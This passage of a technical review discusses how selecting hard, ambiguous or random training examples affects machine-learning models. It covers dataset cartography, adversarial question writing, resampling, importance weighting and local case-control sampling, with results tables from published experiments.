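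These experiments used the datasets' standard labels and did not add annotator mistakes, so they don't show how labelling errors would move the crossover.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Hard examples can also work best when the test requires compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as a sentence that uses known words in an unfamiliar structure. İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023) tested this ability on two artificial datasets in *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. In CFQ, a model translates questions about films into database queries, and in COGS, it translates English sentences into logical formulas. In both, the model writes a whole sequence instead of choosing a class, and an answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right.

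They trained a model for a few epochs and scored each example by the average probability the model gave to the correct output, as Swayamdipta and colleagues had done for classifiers. They then trained new models from scratch on a third or half of the data. The table shows accuracy in percent, using the score that worked best overall.

| Training set | CFQ, a third | CFQ, half | COGS, a third | COGS, half |
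|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-learn | 36.6 | 42.5 | 53.5 | 47.5 |
| Random | 34.0 | 35.2 | 18.7 | 30.2 |
| Ambiguous | 17.7 | 23.0 | 3.3 | 0.05 |
| Easy-to-learn | 12.2 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Full dataset | 38.7 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 36.8 |

Models trained on the hard-to-learn examples did better than models trained on random ones in all four comparisons, and better than models trained on the full dataset in three. Models trained on the easy examples failed completely on COGS, perhaps because easy sentences are short and contain few of the structures that the test combines. With this score, training on hard examples alone also worked better than training on a same-sized mixture of hard and easy ones, although the mixture worked better on CFQ with two other scores.

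The size of the gains on COGS is uncertain. Accuracy there varied by about 7 points between runs, and training on the full dataset gave 42.5% in one set of experiments and 36.8% in the other. This variation is too small to explain the 35-point lead over random selection with a third of the data, but the 2.5-point lead on CFQ is much less certain.

Two features of the experiment removed the usual dangers of hard examples. A program generated both datasets, so they contained no human labelling errors, and a low-scoring example was more likely to be complicated than wrong. İnce and colleagues also ensured that every subset contained the full vocabulary by adding examples that contained the missing words and dropping less informative ones. Ranking by difficulty alone would not guarantee this coverage. They also ran first tests on a dataset of natural requests to a calendar assistant, but say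 more experiments are needed before drawing conclusions about natural language.

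## Does mixing in typical examples help, and how many are needed?

A model that fails to learn from a training set of hard examples can sometimes learn if a few typical ones are added. The most direct evidence comes from Swayamdipta and colleagues, who used WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences that each have a gap and two candidates to fill it. In one sentence, a man buys roses instead of carnations because the ____ "were more beautiful", and the model has to choose which flower fills the gap.

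They trained RoBERTa-large on a third of the questions, chosen in several ways. The in-distribution test came from WinoGrande, and the out-of-distribution test was an older set of similar questions by other researchers. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, in percent. "Ambiguous" questions are those for which the model's probability for the correct answer varied most during training. They picked the "uncertain" questions using a model trained on a random 1% of the questions.

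| Training set | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Most uncertain third | 75.7 | 85.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Easiest-to-learn third | 69.4 | 83.9 |

With about 13,500 training questions, the model did well without typical examples. When trained on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande, it scored 5.4 points higher in-distribution than when trained on a random third, and nearly as high as when trained on the full dataset. Part of the 5.4-point lead may be due to the test questions, since WinoGrande's makers had filtered out the easier ones.

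The out-of-distribution lead is less certain, since that test has only 424 questions and a two-point lead amounts to eight or nine of them. QNLI, a task where a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, provides better evidence. On an out-of-distribution test of more than 5,000 questions, training on the most ambiguous third gave 83.9%, a random third 78.3% and the full dataset 81.7%.

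### Replacing a tenth of the set

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a good model on the most ambiguous 25% of WinoGrande. When they used only the most ambiguous 17%, about 6,900 questions, the model did no better than chance, even after they restarted training from different random starting points. Training on randomly chosen questions worked with as little as 5% of the dataset, about 2,000 questions, and failed only at 1%.

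They then replaced a tenth of the ambiguous 17%, roughly 700 questions, with easy ones. The model learned again and did better in-distribution than when trained on the random 17%. Out-of-distribution, the mixed sets matched the random set or did worse. Replacing too many ambiguous questions lowered accuracy again, as the poor result for the easiest third would suggest.

The model could learn from the ambiguous questions once a few easy ones were included, so the ambiguous ones must have contained useful information. Without the easy ones, the model probably never began to learn, which often happens when large pretrained models are trained on small datasets. A few hundred easy questions may give the first updates a consistent direction. Wrong labels probably weren't the main cause. A simple detector flagged only 31 WinoGrande questions as likely errors, although a manual check found that 13%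 of a sample of the unflagged questions were mislabelled or ambiguous.

The one-tenth figure comes from one task and one model from 2019, with three runs per setting, so it shouldn't be treated as a general rule. Swayamdipta and colleagues describe the best balance between typical and uncertain examples as an open problem. Their ranking also required training on the fully labelled dataset, so a developer can't use it to choose which examples to label first.

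### Mixing with examples that are hard to learn

Typical examples may not help much if the hard ones are the wrong kind. In *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022) repeated part of the experiment on SNLI with a smaller relative of RoBERTa. Every subset contained a third of the dataset, or about 183,000 sentence pairs, split equally among the groups named. The table gives percent accuracy on SNLI's own test set.

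| Training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.8 |
| Ambiguous | 88.9 |
| Easy and ambiguous | 88.1 |
| Random | 87.9 |
| Easy | 82.9 |
| Easy and hard-to-learn | 60.0 |
| Hard-to-learn | 58.6 |
| Easy, hard-to-learn and ambiguous | 51.5 |
| Hard-to-learn and ambiguous | 40.2 |

Replacing half of the ambiguous pairs with easy ones made almost no difference, which fits the WinoGrande result that a third of a large dataset is enough without easy examples. Replacing half of the hard-to-learn pairs with easy ones didn't help much either, and accuracy stayed near 60%. Bishnu and Gondoputro report only one figure per subset, so small differences mean little, but the gap of nearly 30 points between the two mixtures is too large to dismiss.

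Bishnu and Gondoputro suspect that mislabelled pairs were partly responsible, but these are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Swayamdipta and colleagues' detector flagged about 15,000 SNLI pairs as mislabelled. Even if all of them were among the 92,000 hardest pairs, they would make up only a sixth of that group, though the detector could have missed many errors. Another possibility is that the hardest pairs are ones where common patterns lead to the wrong answer, so when they make up half of the training set, they cancel out what the model learns from the easy pairs.

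That would also help to explain why Snijders and colleagues got 79.1% on SNLI from an equal mixture of easy, medium, hard and impossible pairs. They drew from the whole range of difficulty, while Bishnu and Gondoputro combined the easiest and hardest examples. Likewise, when Zheng and colleagues kept a tenth of CIFAR-10, chosen from across the range of difficulty, the subset beat a random one only after they removed the very hardest images.

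*Improving Spoken Language Identification with Map-Mix* (Rajaa, Anandan and colleagues, 2023) combined easy and ambiguous recordings using mixup, which creates artificial examples by averaging pairs of real ones along with their labels. The model was trained to tell 14 dialects apart. Random pairs gave an F1 score of 0.638, and pairing recordings with hard-to-learn ones reduced it to 0.605. Dropping the hard-to-learn recordings and pairing easy ones with ambiguous ones gave 0.644, a negligible gain. Also replacing the fixed labels with graded ones raised the score to 0.658.

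### What mixing does to wrong labels

None of these experiments added wrong labels, but the effect of mixing on their share is easy to calculate. If a fraction m of the training set is random, with an error rate r, and the rest is selected, with an error rate s, the contamination of the mixture is

c = m·r + (1 − m)·s.

With 10% wrong labels in the random half of the training set and 40% in the selected half, 25% of all labels are wrong. Lowering this to 15% would require drawing five-sixths of the set at random.

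This average doesn't show where the errors are. In the earlier case, 10% of the labels are wrong, and all of the errors are in the hardest quarter of the examples, where 40% of the labels are wrong. The table shows training sets of 10,000 examples that combine random examples with examples from that quarter.

| Random share | Wrong labels overall | Wrong labels among hard examples | Examples from the easier three quarters |
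|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 10% | 37% | 40% | 750 |
| 25% | 32.5% | 40% | 1,875 |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 3,750 |
| 75% | 17.5% | 40% | 5,625 |

Mixing in random examples leaves the label error rate in the hard region unchanged, because the hard examples among them are mislabeled just as often. But it gives the model thousands of reliable labels elsewhere. These can help a lot with typical cases, and patterns learned from them may carry over to some hard ones. If 40% of the labels near a boundary are wrong, only better labels or a filter will fix the problem.

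It also matters whether the typical examples replace hard ones or are added to them. Replacing half of 10,000 selected examples reduces the number of wrong labels from 4,000 to 2,500, or 25% of the set. Adding 10,000 random examples instead also results in 25% wrong labels, but their number rises to 5,000. A developer with a fixed labelling budget has to replace hard examples, and so loses some informative ones. Someone pruning a labelled dataset can often add typical examples instead.

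### Questions written to fool a model

Developers can also ask people to write hard examples instead of selecting them from existing data. In adversarial data collection, workers try to write examples that a model gets wrong, and they see the model's answer to each one. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this method by randomly assigning workers to write questions either with a model to fool or without one. All the workers saw the same short passages from Wikipedia, wrote five questions about each, and highlighted the answers. Those with a model earned a bonus for every question it got wrong.

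The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number from each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled the language model BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same workers had written, including those BERT answered correctly. The third came from workers who had no model to fool. The researchers trained BERT on each set alone and then on each set combined with 23,100 ordinary questions from an existing dataset. The table shows BERT's average exact-match score, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, across 12 other question-answering datasets.

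| New questions used for training | Alone | With 23,100 existing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, all fooled BERT | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| Adversarial, drawn at random | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| Written without a model | 33.2 | 35.4 |

Adding ordinary questions clearly helped, but it only reduced the gap between the first and last rows from about ten points to six, even though the existing questions made up two-thirds of the combined set. When BERT trained on the new questions alone, those written without a model gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of the 12 datasets.

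The first two rows come closest here to a mixing experiment at a fixed size. The training sets kept an average of 3.3 of the five questions per passage, so BERT should also have answered at least about two-thirds of the randomly drawn questions incorrectly. Replacing at most about a third of the set with questions that BERT had answered correctly therefore raised the average score by almost seven points.

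One plausible reason for that gain is more stable training. On SQuAD, one of the 12 datasets, the standard deviation of scores over ten runs was 7.6 points after training on the fooling questions alone and 0.5 with the existing questions added. Another is broader coverage, since workers who found that BERT handled dates well stopped asking about them. The held-out part of the fooling set had 50 questions beginning with "when", compared with 103 in the random draw and 148 among the questions written without a model.

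A third possibility is that some workers highlighted the wrong answers. A question counted as fooling BERT if BERT's answer overlapped too little with the worker's, so a question with a badly highlighted answer would count even if BERT was right. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a worker's questions if at least 20% of those checked failed. Some errors would still remain, and they would be concentrated among the questions that "fooled" BERT.

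When Kaushik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the questions that had fooled BERT, it scored six to nine points higher on three earlier adversarial test sets than when they trained it on questions written without a model. The right training set therefore depends partly on whether people will try to fool the model, as spammers do with spam filters but most people who ask a search engine a question do not.

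In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) got a more favourable result by continuing adversarial data collection for much longer. Workers wrote statements about ten passages for a task in which a RoBERTa model judged whether a passage implied a statement. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each of 20 rounds. Experts then wrote a separate test set of nearly 1,000 statements about the same passages, without trying to fool any model.

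Ordinary statements gave the best accuracy after the first four rounds. By the end, training on adversarial statements aimed at the constantly updated model gave the best accuracy, 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary statements. Hacohen and colleagues found a similar switch from typical to uncertain examples as labelling budgets grew. The adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judge them better value in the long run.

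Three features of the experiment protected it from the usual problems with hard examples:

- The models had already trained on three large collections of ordinary sentence pairs, so they knew the typical cases before they saw any adversarial ones.
- At least three other people labelled every statement. Wallace and colleagues kept it only if the first three agreed or, after two more had labelled it, four of the five did. About 63% of the statements aimed at the updated model survived, compared with 70% of the ordinary ones.
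- They kept statements that failed to fool the model. Workers fooled the updated model less often as it improved, so the later rounds added a growing proportion of statements it could already handle.

The advantage was also narrow, because on two tests with other passages, all the models did about equally well, including the one trained on none of the new statements. Each passage had roughly 700 training statements, so the experiment mostly shows that adversarial writing helps to cover a small set of passages thoroughly.

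### More copies of hard examples

Changing a dataset's proportions without collecting new data seems to help much less. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Identifying Key Challenges of Hardness-Based Resampling*, tested whether CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have equal numbers of images in every class, would work better with more images in the hard classes. They measured each class's difficulty by the average AUM of its images and made class sizes proportional to difficulty, keeping the total constant. They also tried stronger versions of this rule. They enlarged the hard classes by copying or blending existing images and shrank the easy classes by removing the easiest images.

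The gap between classes barely changed, though they had expected it to shrink. On CIFAR-10, average recall on the hard classes (the share of their images that the network recognised) changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point under every version they list. On CIFAR-100, the changes were under one percentage point and went in both directions. Removing the 552 CIFAR-100 images most likely to be mislabelled didn't alter the conclusion.

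The most likely explanation is that copies contain no new information. A network already trains on each hard image many times, and another copy only makes that image easier to memorise. Removing easy images did little harm, which suggests that the full datasets had more typical examples than training required.

Class balance mattered much more when Pukowski and Osmani pruned the data, because they were then choosing between different real images. They compared keeping the hardest images across all of CIFAR-10 with keeping the same share of every class. When they removed 70% of the images, the first method kept more of the hard classes, gave 3% higher accuracy and reduced the recall gap between classes from 0.35 to 0.10. The advantage disappeared at higher pruning rates.

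Resampling has a mixed record on datasets with classes of unequal size too. *An empirical evaluation of sampling methods for the classification of imbalanced data* tested seven sampling methods with eight kinds of classifier on 31 datasets and found that resampling usually made little difference and was more likely to hurt than help.

### Random shares in practice

Active learning usually includes some typical examples because it starts from a random set, and a developer can also reserve part of each later batch for random examples. Dasgupta and Hsu's threshold example is a reason to collect many random examples early, since labels for random examples that arrive late can be outweighed by those for uncertain ones.

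The number of random examples matters more than their share of the mix for discovering groups that the model is confidently wrong about. The chance that n random examples miss a group with frequency g is (1 − g)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of including at least one member takes about 3/g examples.

| Group's share of the data | Random examples for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
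| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A random sample of 300 examples is enough to find groups that make up 1% of the data. That is 3% of a labelling budget of 10,000 examples, but all of a budget of 300. One example won't teach a model much about a group, but it can alert a developer to look for more.

Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare cases. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier to detect sexual, hateful, violent and other undesired text. Only 0.017% of the sampled user prompts contained hateful threats, so a random sample would need about 17,600 prompts to have a 95% chance of including one.

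They therefore used three pipelines at once to choose examples from production traffic. The first picked texts at random, to keep some of the data representative. The second picked at random from texts that the current model scored above a threshold for some category, to find likely violations. The third picked the texts with scores closest to 0.5. They adjusted the mixture over time based on shifts in traffic and which categories most needed work, but they don't report the proportions.

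The labels show how much the mixture's selection differed from ordinary traffic. Safe texts were still the majority, but they made up 59.5% of the selection, compared with 96.6% of the random sample. Every undesired category was at least ten times as common in the selection as in the random sample.

Markov and colleagues also trained two series of models, both starting from 6,000 public examples and adding about 2,000 production texts in each of three rounds. The mixture improved the models more than random selection did in every category. This is good evidence for directed selection when violations are rare, but it shows little about how much the random pipeline contributed, because they didn't test the mixture without it.

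Training data can lack ordinary, harmless uses of particular phrases. The researchers found that an early model treated the words "all immigrants" as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training texts that contained the phrase were hateful. A random sample of traffic might never include enough harmless uses to correct this, so they wrote templates and filled them with either groups of people or objects. They labelled an insult about a group as hateful and the same words about a blanket as safe.

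Adding 69,000 such examples to a training set of public data raised the score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect, but lowered the score for extremely graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from production raised the two scores to 0.843 and 0.443. The most useful ordinary examples were probably those from the traffic the classifier would be used on.

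Label quality needs separate checks in a mixed set because most texts are safe, so an annotator who misses nearly every violation can still agree with an expert on almost all of a random sample. For each category, Markov and colleagues therefore audited ten texts that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the model scored as likely violations. They also trained two models on separate halves of the data and used each to check the labels in the other half. If more than 30% of an audited sample of the disagreements was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the disagreements.

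These checks matter because more data doesn't necessarily make up for bad labels. Performance got worse when the researchers added machine-written examples with unchecked labels, even though there were twice as many of them as there were examples in the existing training set.

### Weighting as an alternative to mixing

Instead of changing which examples are in the training set, developers can change how much each one counts. Importance weighting gives an example a weight of 1/a, where a is its probability of selection. The average loss over all N examples is then estimated by

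(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ/aᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and the sum runs over the selected examples.

Suppose a dataset has 900 typical examples with a loss of 0.1 each and 100 hard ones with a loss of 1.0 each, so the average loss is 0.19. Selecting every hard example and one in ten typical examples gives a training set of 190, with an average loss of 0.57. If each selected typical example gets a weight of 10, the weighted average loss is (100 × 1.0 + 90 × 10 × 0.1)/1,000 = 0.19, the same as for the full dataset.

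The weights correct for the selection but not for wrong labels. If 40 of the hard examples are mislabelled, they make up 21% of the selected set. Weighting reduces their influence to 4%, their share of the original dataset. Weighted training therefore has the same objective as training on all the data, including the wrong labels.

Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate it. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an example's weight. Here it is about 110, so the 190 examples estimate an average roughly as precisely as 110 equally weighted ones.

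Weighting reduces the effective sample size much more when the training set mixes random and uncertain examples from a large pool. Suppose a developer takes the 500 most uncertain examples from a pool of 100,000 and 500 random ones from the rest. Weighting each example by the inverse of its chance of selection gives each uncertain example a weight of 1 and each random one a weight of 199. The effective sample size drops from 1,000 to about 505, and the uncertain half contributes almost nothing to the estimate. Full weighting therefore removes the bias, but also most of the influence that the uncertain examples were chosen to have. A developer can keep that influence by leaving the mixture unweighted and accepting some bias.

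Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, found a more efficient correction for logistic regression. It works on data that already has labels, each either 0 or 1:

1. A rough first model, the pilot, gives each example x a probability p̃(x) of having label 1.
2. Each example is kept with probability |y − p̃(x)|, where y is its label, so the ones that surprise the pilot are the most likely to stay.
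3. A new model is fitted to the kept examples, and the pilot's coefficients are added to its own.

The last step works because the selection changes the odds in a known way. If the true probability of label 1 at some point is p and the pilot's estimate is p̃, the odds among the kept examples are p(1 − p̃) to (1 − p)p̃, which equals the true odds divided by the pilot's odds. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds, where this division becomes a subtraction, so adding the pilot's coefficients reverses it.

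Suppose 1,000 examples have the same measurements, 950 of them have label 1, and a pilot model gives label 1 a probability of 0.9.

| Label | Examples | Chance of being kept | Kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 0.1 | 95 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |

The odds among the 140 kept examples are 95 to 45, or 2.11. Multiplying by the pilot's odds of 9 gives 19, which is exactly 950 to 50.

Now suppose that all 50 examples with label 0 are labelling errors. They make up 5% of the original examples but 32% of the kept ones, so selection has raised the error rate about sixfold. The corrected model still gives label 1 a probability of 95%, just as the full dataset would. The correction brings the error rate back to its original 5%, which does not harm the classification here because the correct label is still far more likely. If 60% of the original labels had been wrong, the corrected model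 would have chosen the wrong label.

Fithian and Hastie prove that the estimated coefficients have exactly twice the variance of those from the full dataset, even when the kept set is a tiny part of it. The proof assumes a very large dataset, a logistic model that fits the data, and a pilot model that is fitted on separate data and approaches the right answer. Keeping more examples lowers the variance. If every chance of selection is multiplied by five, and examples whose chance would exceed 1 are weighted instead, the variance is only 20% higher than with the full dataset. On very unbalanced data, this makes the kept set about three times as large.

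Their paper also shows why a common, cruder correction can fail. That method takes equal numbers from both classes and then adjusts only the model's constant term. In an invented example, eating oatmeal greatly raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else, but the model has only one oatmeal effect for everyone. The model estimates that oatmeal raises the odds of disease about fourfold when it is fitted to the whole population, but cuts them by more than half when it is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people. The balanced sample gives more influence to people without a family history, and adjusting the constant term doesn't reverse that. Local case-control sampling avoids this problem if the pilot is good enough.

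These guarantees are for logistic regression and may not carry over to large neural networks. A network that can fit every training label ends up with almost no loss on any of them, so weighting the examples may have little effect on the final result. Horváth and colleagues also tested gradient-norm sampling, which weights its updates in the same way, and found that unbiased updates can fail when the wrong labels are on the images with the largest gradients.
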